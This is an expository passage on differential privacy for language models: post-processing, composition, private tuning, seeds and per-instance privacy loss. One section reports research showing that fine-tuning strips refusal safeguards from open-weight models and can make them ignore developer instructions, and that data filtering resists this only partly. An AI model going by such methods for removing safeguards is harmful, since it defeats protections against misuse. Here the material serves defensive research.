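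Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had the models write encyclopedia articles and compared each claim with Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, against 52% for Gemma 3 1B. On scientific topics, the figures were 40% and 50%. There, VaultGemma did no better than a GPT-2 model that had probably never seen the Wikipedia articles. Another language model checked the claims, and its judgments often differed from human annotators', so the individual percentages are rough.

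A further experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests that this happens because the noise that hides a private detail in one record also hides a rare but useful fact. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them even at that rate.

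### Public data outside the guarantee

Most developers avoid much of this loss of accuracy by starting from a model already trained on public web data without differential privacy, then fine-tuning it on the sensitive data with DP-SGD. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes language models that lost only a little accuracy this way. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the best private result without such pretraining was about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. With pretraining on 4 billion web images, accuracy reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

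Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini compare these figures in a position paper, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), but object to calling the resulting models privacy-preserving, because the guarantee gives "absolutely no privacy" to anyone whose data was in the pretraining set. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². The model then recites the phone number of Peter W., a real person, which GPT-2 learned from the web. The company can truthfully say that its guarantee still holds, because the number came from the pretraining data.

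Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini disagree that the harm was done by whoever put the number online and that the public merely needs a better explanation of the guarantee. Peter had posted his number in one context, and a model can spread it to many others. People already find differential privacy hard to understand, and dividing their data into protected and unprotected parts makes it harder. Some web data was also never meant to be public. According to one news report, the coding assistant Copilot reproduced a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, which the owner had uploaded by accident.

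Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also question how much the accuracy figures show about learning from sensitive data. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without any training on that dataset. Formally, this is perfect privacy, with ε = 0. But CLIP had already learned from similar web images, and there may be no similar public data for hospital scans. Later work got good results on medical images with public pretraining. They accept this as evidence against their worry, but note that the work did not include a model trained privately from scratch, so it remains unclear how much the public data contributed.

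The disagreement is about which data the guarantee should cover, so a smaller ε for fine-tuning cannot settle it. In the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) defines the aim narrowly as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction attacks. That accurately describes what such a guarantee covers, but it does not cover Peter W. Private fine-tuning of a model like VaultGemma would cover the pretraining data as well, but each dataset would have its own ε and unit of privacy.

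## What can be done to a model afterwards without weakening the guarantee

Developers usually change a model after training, for example by compressing it or fine-tuning it for a new task. If they publish its weights, others may change it further. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after these changes as long as nobody uses the private data again. This property, called immunity to post-processing, can be proved from the definition of differential privacy in a few lines.

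### The proof

Let f be any function that takes a model as its input. It might return a smaller model, a chatbot's reply or an attacker's guess about Alice. Let T be any set of possible results. The preimage of T, written f⁻¹(T), is the set of models that f maps into T. So f(M(D)) is in T exactly when M(D) is in f⁻¹(T), and the two events have the same probability.

The original inequality holds for every set of models, and f⁻¹(T) is a set of models. Therefore

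Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

This is the definition of differential privacy for the combined procedure, with the same ε and δ. For example, suppose f rounds every weight to one decimal place and T contains a single rounded model. The preimage of T is the small box of models whose weights round to those values. Alice's record can raise the probability that training produces a model in this box by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ, so the same limit applies to the probability of getting the rounded model.

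Many later steps are random. Fine-tuning shuffles its examples, for instance, and a chatbot picks its words by chance. *Lecture 5* (Smith, 2023) writes such a step as a fixed function g of the model and a variable R that holds all the step's random choices. For any particular value r of R, g(·, r) involves no chance, so the proof above applies. Averaging the resulting inequalities over all values of r, weighted by their probabilities, leaves ε and δ unchanged.

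This argument requires R to be independent of the random numbers M used during training. Otherwise, fixing r would also change the distribution of M(D), and the original inequality would no longer apply.

The function f can be arbitrarily complex and can involve other datasets, more training and human judgement, provided that the private data affects them only through the model. But later steps that preserve a guarantee don't create one that training didn't provide, which is why private fine-tuning could not protect Peter W.'s phone number.

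### Using the data twice

When a later step does use the private data again, the losses add up. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict readmissions and another to predict drug side effects, both on the same patient records and both with ε = 2 and δ = 0. For any pair of models a₁ and a₂, the probability that the hospital produces both is

Pr[M₁(D) = a₁] · Pr[M₂(a₁, D) = a₂].

Replacing D with D′ multiplies or divides each factor by at most e², so it multiplies or divides the product by at most e⁴. The two releases together therefore have an ε of at most 4. An attacker who started out 1% sure that Alice was a patient could become at most 6.9% sure after one release and 35.5% sure after both. If the two algorithms also have δ terms, those add up as well.

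M₂ takes a₁ as an input because the hospital may design the second project after seeing the first result. In Smith's example, an analyst publishes noisy counts of people with diabetes and people with high blood pressure. If both counts are at least 100, the analyst next asks how many people have both conditions. Otherwise, the analyst asks about heart disease. The sum still holds if the second algorithm satisfies its own guarantee for every possible result of the first.

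Private fine-tuning meets this condition because a₁ is the set of pretrained weights, and the proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights. If a developer pretrains at ε = 2 and then fine-tunes on the same records with DP-SGD at ε = 2, the total ε is at most 4.

The rule also applies to organisations that never coordinate, such as the two hospitals that both held Alice's record. Each hospital can truthfully report its own figure without knowing the total.

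### Sorting the later steps

The table applies these two rules to common things people do with a model. In each case, the original training algorithm had ε = 2 and δ = 0. The last column gives the bound for the original records.

| Later step | Does it use the private records again? | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | No | 2 |
| Storing the weights with fewer digits (quantizing) | No, unless the developer tunes the rounding on the private records | 2 |
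| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | No | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on the same records with DP-SGD at ε = 2 | Yes | 4 |
| Fine-tuning on the same records with ordinary SGD | Yes | None |
| Keeping the best of ten runs, each with ε = 2 | Yes | 20, or 4 to 6 if the number of runs is random |
| Publishing the random seed | No, but it reveals the noise | None |

Publishing the weights does not weaken the guarantee, because the analysis of DP-SGD already assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient. But the guarantee does not automatically extend to other files in the same release. For example, Google reused VaultGemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from earlier models, and the *VaultGemma* technical report describes it as non-private.

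Quantizing is a borderline case because some methods choose how to round the weights by running sample text through the model. If that text comes from the private records, quantizing uses those records again and is no longer post-processing.

Fine-tuning data is unrelated to the original training data only if the developer also chose it without using the training records. If a developer searches those records for cases that the model handles badly and writes new examples to fix them, the old records influence the new examples even though no text is copied. When the new data is independent, the people in it still get no protection unless the developer also uses differential privacy for the fine-tuning.

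### Choosing the best of several runs

Developers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and keep the best model. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows that the chosen setting alone can reveal who was in the data.

Papernot and Steinke trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of points, 40 in all, with one hyperparameter, α, that controlled how heavily training penalised misclassified points. They then added eight outliers to one of the groups. Accuracy peaked at around α = 8 with the outliers, but without them raising α made accuracy worse. Someone who learned that the developer chose α = 8 could therefore infer that the outliers were present. Papernot and Steinke constructed the example to make the effect visible, and they describe hyperparameters as a narrow channel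 for leaks. Still, it shows a gap in the common practice of tuning without privacy and then running DP-SGD once with the best settings.

Tuning with DP-SGD itself closes that gap, but every run then uses the data. The ε for publishing only the best run can be as high as the sum of the ε values of all the runs. Suppose a training algorithm returns a useless model with probability 20% if Alice's record is in the data and 10% if it is not. That factor of 2 corresponds to ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. A developer runs the algorithm ten times and publishes the best model, which is useless only if all ten runs failed. The probability of this is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, with Alice's record and 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, without it. The factor is now 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ε has grown from 0.69 to 6.9.

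A δ of 10⁻⁵ would cover an event this rare. With that δ, the known bounds grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of runs. That is still a large increase for a search over hundreds of settings.

Making the number of runs random preserves much more of the guarantee. Suppose the developer stops after each run with probability 10%, which gives ten runs on average, and again publishes the best model. The published model is now useless with probability 2.4% if Alice's record is present and 1.1% if it is absent, a factor of about 2.2 instead of 1,024. Most of these failures happen when the developer makes only one run, which is a tenth of the time, and in a single run Alice's record can change the probability of failure by a factor of only 2.

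Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that when δ = 0, this stopping rule at most triples ε, whatever the average number of runs. Papernot and Steinke reduced the factor from three to two by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution. For algorithms with Gaussian noise, their bounds grow with the logarithm of the average number of runs.

The developer has to keep to the number of runs drawn, though. If that number is one and the result is poor, the developer must publish that result or nothing, because another try would be a different procedure with a larger ε. Papernot and Steinke found this a practical obstacle, since the most likely number of runs under these distributions is one. In a search for the best learning rate on handwritten digits, they got better accuracy for the same privacy with a Poisson distribution, which clusters more tightly around its average. A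 Poisson draw can also be zero, in which case the developer has to publish something that doesn't depend on the data.

Organisations have used such methods on real data. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) describes sampling candidate configurations with a private selection algorithm and checking the results against noisy acceptance criteria. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to developers who start from a required accuracy and look for the smallest privacy loss that achieves it. The method at most doubles the original budget, and the final guarantee depends on which result the developer releases.

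Most researchers leave tuning out of the stated ε. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is still common to tune exhaustively and count the privacy loss of only one run. *DC-SGD* (2025), a paper on choosing the clipping bound, reports that most existing work ignores the privacy loss from tuning. VaultGemma may be an example. To plan its training, Google ran each trial configuration with seven learning rates and fitted curves to further runs of five lengths. The technical report lists ε = 2.0 beside the settings of the final run and does not state whether the figure includes the trial runs, or which data those runs used.

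Leaving tuning out of the privacy accounting may matter little for DP-SGD. Xiang and colleagues confirmed with a constructed example that the general bound is close to the true privacy loss in the worst case. But when they audited DP-SGD, an attacker with realistic access detected hardly any leakage from tuning beyond that of a single run. Even their strongest attacker detected far less leakage than the bound allows, and they proved a tighter bound for DP-SGD. An audit cannot show that the remaining gap is harmless, so a developer who counts only a single run should say so. Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting privacy loss both with and without tuning when the full figure looks unacceptably high.

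### Publishing the random seed

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so researchers often publish their seeds to let others reproduce their results. For a differentially private algorithm, publishing the seed destroys the guarantee.

The noisy count of green-eyed people came out as 412, which left an attacker at most 75% sure whether Bob has green eyes. If the attacker also has the random seed, they can rerun the generator and find, say, that the noise was +1. The true count was therefore 411. The attacker already knew of 411 other people with green eyes, so Bob does not have green eyes.

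Post-processing does not cover publishing the seed along with the weights, because the seed determines all of the algorithm's coin flips. A procedure that publishes both is a new algorithm with a different guarantee. For any given seed, apart from small rounding differences between computers, D produces exactly one model and D′ produces another. The set of seed-model pairs that D can produce therefore has probability 1 under D and close to 0 under D′, which no finite ε allows unless δ is close to 1.

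Attackers can sometimes recover an unpublished seed. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, points out that a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can try one by one. This takes little computation for a noisy count, but far more for a neural network if each guess means repeating the training. People also tend to pick the same seeds, especially 0, 1, 42 and 1234. Some generators have weaknesses too. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, the default in many programming languages, can work out its entire internal state.

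Holohan therefore recommends cryptographically secure generators for any release of sensitive data, and ordinary seeded ones for tests and publications where privacy is not a concern. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) advises developers never to save the seeds. The team that released Israel's birth data replaced the standard generator in its software with a secure one.

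Even a secure generator weakens the guarantee slightly. The definition assumes perfect randomness, so it holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. With pseudorandom noise, the guarantee holds only against attackers who cannot break the generator, which is the same standard of protection that encryption offers.

### Why refusals do not survive later changes

A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests can measure how often it refuses, but that figure describes the model as tested, and fine-tuning can lower it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals did not persist after modification in any of the 21 open-weight models tested, and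 noted that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also erode them.

The proof at the start of this section helps explain the difference. A refusal rate of 99% places a model in the set of models that usually refuse. After fine-tuning, the model is still in that set only if the original was in the set's preimage, meaning the models that still usually refuse after fine-tuning. Testing the original model's refusal rate doesn't establish this. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its inequality covers every set of models, including every preimage.

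Differential privacy limits how much information about a record reaches the weights, and no later computation can extract information that isn't there. A model that refuses to explain something, however, may still contain the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning usually makes superficial changes to a model and leaves its existing abilities in place. Further fine-tuning can then undo those changes.

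Anyone who downloads VaultGemma can make it rude, or train it to ignore every instruction from Google, without changing the stated ε for its pretraining sequences. A refusal rate is more durable when users can reach a model only through the developer's servers, because the developer controls the changes, but it needs measuring again after each one.

### Removing hazardous text before pretraining

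The safety measure most similar to differential privacy is to filter dangerous information out of the training data. If the filter judges each document separately, adding a document that it removes does not change the distribution of trained models. That document therefore has ε = 0, and no post-processing of the model can change this.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the approach with language models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out documents on dual-use biology, meaning research with both beneficial and dangerous applications. A program first checked every document against a list of specialist terms, and more than 90% passed. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then examine any document containing two or more of the terms. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the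 language model.

They compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The looser one used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of that phase's documents.

To measure the effect without testing dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version. They showed no measurable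 loss of general knowledge.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on the biology questions did not rise. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia corresponds to post-processing because it adds nothing about the removed subject, so the ε = 0 argument predicts that the filtered models' scores would not rise.

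O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The argument from differential privacy no longer applies here, because training on the removed subject again is like fine-tuning on private records with ordinary SGD, which leaves no bound. The resistance is an experimental finding about these models and this amount of text.

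O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute, since creating the public collection of biology papers and test questions cost more than $200,000. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the final phase of training worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

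#### What filtering leaves open

The value ε = 0 applies only to the documents that the filter removed. The model can still learn a fact that a removed document contained if the fact also appears in documents that the filter missed, much as VaultGemma can learn a fact that many of its training sequences repeat.

People can also supply the missing information in the prompt after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together.

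Information supplied in the prompt matters more for safety than for privacy. If an attacker learns Alice's diagnosis from a newspaper and types it into a chatbot, differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the chatbot's training did not reveal the diagnosis. For safety, a dangerous answer can do harm even if the information came from the prompt. Still, someone who can find the text and paste it into a prompt could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for this weakness in models that stay on the developer's servers, where the provider could let the model use a database of dual-use research only for trusted users.

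Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained without toxic text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering's success depends on how precise the target is. Specific scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, while a model can be abusive, or willing to help with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge.

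Filtering may not stop a model from inferring a missing fact from the general biology left in its training data, just as differential privacy could not protect Mary from a study's general findings. The models in this experiment were poorly suited to such reasoning because they handled only text, had no training in following instructions and were weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues left more capable models to future work, so their results do not show how much a stronger model could reconstruct.

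## The privacy loss of the one model that is released

A developer who trains with differential privacy reports one ε and one δ for all the models that the training algorithm could have returned. Some of those models reveal more about Alice than others, and the developer releases only one of them. The privacy loss measures how much a particular output reveals, and it is the quantity that the accountant in DP-SGD adds up.

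Let D be a dataset without a certain person's data and D′ the same dataset with it. The privacy loss of an output o is

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D′) = o] / Pr[M(D) = o] ).

For outputs that vary continuously, such as weights, the two probabilities are densities. A loss of 0 means that the output was equally likely whether or not the person took part, so it is not evidence either way. A positive loss is evidence that they took part, and a negative loss is evidence that they did not. The output is random, so its privacy loss is a random variable.

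### One noisy count

Suppose that a program counts the green-eyed people in a dataset and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Bob has green eyes, and an attacker wants to know whether he is in the dataset. The attacker knows that it contains 411 other people with green eyes, so the true count is 411 without Bob and 412 with him. Let o be the published figure minus 411. Without Bob, o follows a bell curve centred on 0, and with him it follows one centred on 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the two curves is

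L(o) = o²/2 − (o − 1)²/2 = o − 1/2.

If Bob is in the dataset, o has a mean of 1, so his privacy loss is normally distributed with a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Published figure | Privacy loss | Attacker's belief that Bob is in the data, starting from 50% | Chance of a figure this high or higher, with Bob | The same, without Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | −1.5 | 18% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
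| 411 | −0.5 | 38% | 84.1% | 50% |
| 412 | 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 413 | 1.5 | 82% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 414 | 2.5 | 92% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Bob is lucky if the program prints 410, because the attacker then wrongly thinks that he is probably absent. He is unlucky if it prints 414. The developer cannot promise him a lucky release, but can promise that very unlucky ones are rare. With Bob in the data, the loss exceeds 2.5 about 2.3% of the time. For all other outputs, his presence multiplies the probability by at most e^2.5. So for every set S,

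Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^2.5 · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + 0.023.

The same argument works with D and D′ exchanged, so the program is (2.5, 0.023)-differentially private. This single guarantee covers every row of the table.

This δ is larger than necessary because it counts the whole probability of the outputs with a loss above 2.5, although the factor e^2.5 already allows for part of it. Subtracting that part gives the smallest valid δ, about 0.0063. *Brownian Noise Reduction* (2022) notes that a limit on how often the loss exceeds ε, known as probabilistic differential privacy, implies ordinary differential privacy but is not equivalent to it.

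The same program also satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.13, or with ε = 4 and δ = 0.00005. An algorithm therefore has a curve of valid (ε, δ) pairs, and a developer who quotes one pair has picked one point on that curve. With Gaussian noise, no finite ε allows δ = 0, because the privacy loss has no upper limit.

Privacy losses from independent steps add up. If the program instead published a hundred counts, each with noise of standard deviation 10, each count's loss would have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The total loss would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as for the single count above. The mean grows with the number of steps, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so ε grows slowly as long as the noise is large.

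Newer privacy accountants calculate the distribution of this total numerically, whereas Abadi and colleagues tracked only its moments. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports that industry and academia have adopted these newer accountants because their bounds are tighter. According to *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), open-source software can do the calculation for DP-SGD even when neighbouring datasets differ by a group of examples.

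### What a small δ can hide

The earlier algorithm, which publishes each person's record in the clear with probability δ and otherwise leaves it out, satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy. If we run it on D and D′ with the same coin flips for everyone except Bob, the two outputs differ only if Bob's coin makes the program publish his record, which happens with probability δ. Bob's presence therefore cannot change the probability of any set of outputs by more than δ.

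With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁶, the algorithm exposes one person on average. About 37% of runs expose nobody, 37% expose one person and 26% expose two or more. If the algorithm publishes Bob's record, his privacy loss is infinite, because that output was impossible without him. Otherwise his loss is almost exactly zero. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁹ cuts the chance that a run exposes anyone to about one in a thousand.

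The noisy count also has a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁶, at an ε of about 4.9, but its failures are much less severe. Bob's loss exceeds 4.9 about five times in a million, and the chance that it exceeds 10 is around 10⁻²¹. The full curve of δ against ε distinguishes these two kinds of failure, which a single pair of values can't do. As ε rises, the noisy count's δ falls towards zero, while the record-publishing algorithm's δ stays at 10⁻⁶.

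### Judging the loss after the output is known

Differential privacy takes the worst case over datasets, over people and, apart from the allowance δ, over outputs. Several refinements replace one or more of these worst cases with the actual dataset, person or output.

| Guarantee | Dataset | Person | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Any | Any | Any |
| Ex post | Any | Any | The one released |
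| Per-instance | The actual one | One particular person | Any |
| Ex post per-instance | The actual one | One particular person | The one released |
| Output-specific individual | Any | One particular person | The observed models, except the last |

*Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017) introduced the ex post version. The ex post loss of an output is its largest privacy loss over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. One example in the paper is an analyst who repeats an algorithm with privacy parameter ε′ until the result is good enough. Without a cap on the number of rounds, the analyst cannot state a finite ε in advance. But if the analyst stops after k rounds, the loss is at most kε′.

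The algorithm that publishes the whole dataset on heads and a blank page on tails has no useful privacy guarantee before it runs. Afterward, the loss depends on what it published. The blank page has an ex post loss of 0, because every dataset produces it with the same probability, while the published dataset has an infinite loss. Calculating the loss still requires knowing the algorithm, since a different one might have printed a blank page only when Bob was absent.

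Ligett and colleagues designed a method for analysts who need a fixed accuracy and want as much privacy as it allows. It prepares several versions of a result, for example with ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and releases them from the noisiest onwards until one is accurate enough. If the noise in each version were independent, releasing all four would give a total privacy loss of 1.5. The method instead makes each noisier version by adding more noise to a more accurate one. The noisier versions are then post-processing of the last one released, so the total privacy loss for all four is 0.8. Checking the accuracy privately adds a further fixed amount to the privacy loss.

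They used Laplace noise, whose probability falls by a constant factor with each step away from zero. Gaussian noise does not fit their definition. The figure of 412 could in principle have come from a dataset with no green-eyed people, for which the loss would be 411.5, or from a dataset of any size with an even larger loss. The worst-case loss over all datasets is infinite, even if the actual dataset is ordinary.

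*Brownian Noise Reduction* therefore lets the loss exceed its stated limit with probability δ. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, prove that this relaxed version is not immune to post-processing. For example, suppose message A has a 1% chance of appearing with Bob's data and no chance without it, while message B has a 9% chance with his data and 3.3% without. B has a loss of 1, so the loss exceeds 1 only when A appears, which is 1% of the time. If someone replaces both messages with "A or B", the new message has a 10% chance with Bob's data and 3.3% without, for a loss of 1.1. The loss now exceeds 1 in 10% of cases, although the new message reveals less than the old ones.

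Räisä and colleagues show that the original ex post definition does survive post-processing, and they propose another that also works with Gaussian noise. The new definition limits an average of the privacy loss, as the moments accountant does. They treat the reported ε as part of the output, because the amount of noise an analyst needed can reveal something about the data. In their experiments, an algorithm relaxed the privacy of synthetic data and of a fine-tuned image classifier until accuracy on a private validation set was high enough. Earlier methods could check accuracy only on the training set. Ghazi and colleagues proposed the same new definition in parallel, along with one modelled on (ε, δ)-differential privacy. It is still unknown whether the one modelled on (ε, δ)-differential privacy survives post-processing.

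Combining several ex post guarantees also needed new theory. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) gave a basic rule for adding them up, which an analyst can use to decide when to stop asking questions.

### Fixing the dataset and the person

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) instead fixes the dataset and the person and leaves only the output uncertain. It applies the usual inequality to that pair, so ε becomes a function of both. An algorithm with a worst-case ε of 10 might have ε = 0.1 for a particular person in a particular dataset.

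For a count there is no difference, because adding Bob changes the total by 1 whatever the other records contain. For an average the difference can be large. Suppose a town of 10,000 households has an average income of $60,000, and the statistics office publishes this average with Laplace noise whose probability falls by a factor of e for every $1,000 away from zero. Adding a household that earns $100,000 moves the average by about $4, so its ε is 0.004. Adding one that earns $10 billion moves it by about $1 million, so its ε is about 1,000.

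Wang uses a similar case to ask whether the larger number matters. Anyone could infer from the published average that the richest person in the world does not live in the town, but that person would hardly consider this a breach of privacy. A worst-case guarantee has to cover them, while a per-instance guarantee can describe the people in the data. In a simulated linear regression, the per-instance analysis showed that people in the dataset had more than ten times as much protection as the standard analysis had shown.

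For linear regression, Wang finds that a person's privacy loss depends on how unusual their record is and how badly the model predicts it. Someone whose record resembles many others has little effect on the fitted line. This per-instance figure doesn't replace the standard guarantee, which holds whoever else is in the data. Wang also warns that the figure depends on the entire dataset, so the organisation holding the data should keep it confidential, even from the people concerned.

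### How a person's privacy loss can reveal the data

Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, fix the dataset, the person and the output, and take the absolute value of the privacy loss. The result describes that one release exactly, with no averaging. They also show why an organisation can't simply publish this value.

Suppose the noisy count of green-eyed people comes out as 412.3, and the true count is 411. Carol has green eyes and knows that she is not in the dataset. Adding her would make the count 412, so the absolute value of her loss is

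|412.3 − 411 − 1/2| = 0.8.

If the organisation tells her this figure, she can work out the true count. It must be 412.3 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 411 or 412.3 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 412.6, and only 411 is a whole number. Carol has removed the noise completely, as she could with the random seed. If she also knows that 411 other people in the data have green eyes, she knows that Bob was not counted.

The organisation calculates Carol's loss from the raw data, so the loss leaks the count. Post-processing gives no protection, and the original ε does not cover this extra figure.

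Redberg and Wang offer two remedies for models such as logistic regression, trained by adding a random term to the quantity that training minimises:

- The organisation publishes a formula into which anyone can enter their own record. It returns an upper limit on their loss that holds with high probability and depends on other people's data only through the released model. It therefore costs no additional privacy.
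- The organisation adds noise to the data-dependent parts of the loss and publishes those as well, which uses some of the privacy budget.

They compared the two on records of 30,000 credit card clients, with a total ε of 1. The second remedy estimated the losses more accurately when they used only 0.2 of the budget for the model and 0.8 for the report, but that split makes the model less accurate. Once they counted the privacy loss from the report, the advantage disappeared. They recommend the free formula for models of this type. The method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, whose final weights depend on the path that training took.

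### Individual accounting for DP-SGD

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) treat that path as known in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The standard analysis assumes that every example's gradient has the maximum length C, but many gradients are shorter. If an example's gradient has a tenth of that length, then in a step that uses the example, its privacy loss averages a hundredth of the worst case and varies a tenth as much. Yu and colleagues measure the gradients along the sequence of models that training produced, add up each example's privacy losses and convert the sum into an individual ε.

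Calculating each example's privacy loss separately would have taken more than seven hours for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs. Rounding the gradient lengths to one of a hundred values reduced this to less than three seconds. Yu and colleagues also measured the lengths only occasionally, and the resulting estimates of privacy loss correlated almost perfectly with the exact values for 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

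On CIFAR-10, the standard ε was 7.8. Individual values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with a median of 6.7, and about 35% of the examples reached the maximum. Most people in such a dataset would therefore gain little from the finer analysis, because an attacker can still become almost certain at ε = 6.7. The results were much better on handwritten digits, where the maximum was 2.4, the median was 0.43, and only about 3% of examples reached the maximum. Ignoring δ, an attacker who started out 50% sure could become 92% sure at that maximum, but only 61% sure at the median.

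Examples that the model fitted badly had less privacy. On every dataset, the correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final training error was above 0.9. The pattern also held between groups:

- On CIFAR-10, the model was least accurate on cats and most accurate on cars. The average ε for cats was 44.2% higher than for cars.
- On a set of face photographs, Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict gender. It was least accurate for people labelled Asian and most accurate for those labelled Indian, and the average ε of the first group was 35.1% higher.

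The gap depends on the settings. In a smaller network, cutting the clipping bound to a third raised the average ε from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats, but only from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships. Developers often improve accuracy for a poorly served group by giving its examples more weight in training. Yu and colleagues point out that this would widen the privacy gap.

They also checked whether the differences appeared in a simple membership inference attack that looks for examples with a low error. Against the privately trained models, the attack did little better than chance for every group. Against ordinary models, it succeeded 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships. The individual values therefore predicted which groups were at greater risk without differential privacy, but the attack was too weak to confirm a difference between groups when the models were trained privately.

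Yu and colleagues argue that a developer can tell Alice her own ε without harming anyone else. Unlike Carol's loss, which depended directly on the true count, Alice's ε depends only on her record and on the sequence of models, and the DP-SGD guarantee already covers that whole sequence. Publishing Alice's ε to everyone would reveal something about her, but the developer can publish noisy averages of ε instead. With an additional privacy loss of ε = 0.1, the published average for the digits was 0.681, compared with a true value of 0.686.

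### Whether an individual ε is a guarantee

The individual values are less firmly justified than the standard ε. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that these values would be guarantees only if the intermediate models were not random, and in DP-SGD those models are random. Yu and colleagues calculate the privacy loss of a procedure in which every step starts from the model that was actually observed, but in real training Alice's record also affects which models appear along the way.

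Yu and colleagues' formal definition does not close this gap. It applies the (ε, δ) inequality only to outputs that share the observed sequence of models up to the last step. Training follows exactly that sequence with probability far below δ, so the inequality holds for any ε. The individual figures are better read as a measure of how strongly each example could have influenced the updates in one run.

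Thudi and colleagues recover a valid guarantee by returning to Wang's approach of fixing the dataset and the person and leaving the training run random. They add a second reason why the standard ε can be too high. Even if Alice's gradient is large, many other groups of examples may produce nearly the same update, so an observer could not attribute the update to her. Their proof bounds her total privacy loss using the expected loss at each step, which they estimate by repeating the training several times.

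For some examples in standard datasets, the resulting ε was less than a tenth of the usual one. Examples that the model classified correctly again had more privacy than those it got wrong. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could treat an example with a very small ε as already unlearned, but warn that doing so can undermine other privacy guarantees. Their bound is valid because it averages over possible training runs, so it does not give Alice's loss for the released model.

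## Whether a guarantee about a procedure can be relied on in a single case

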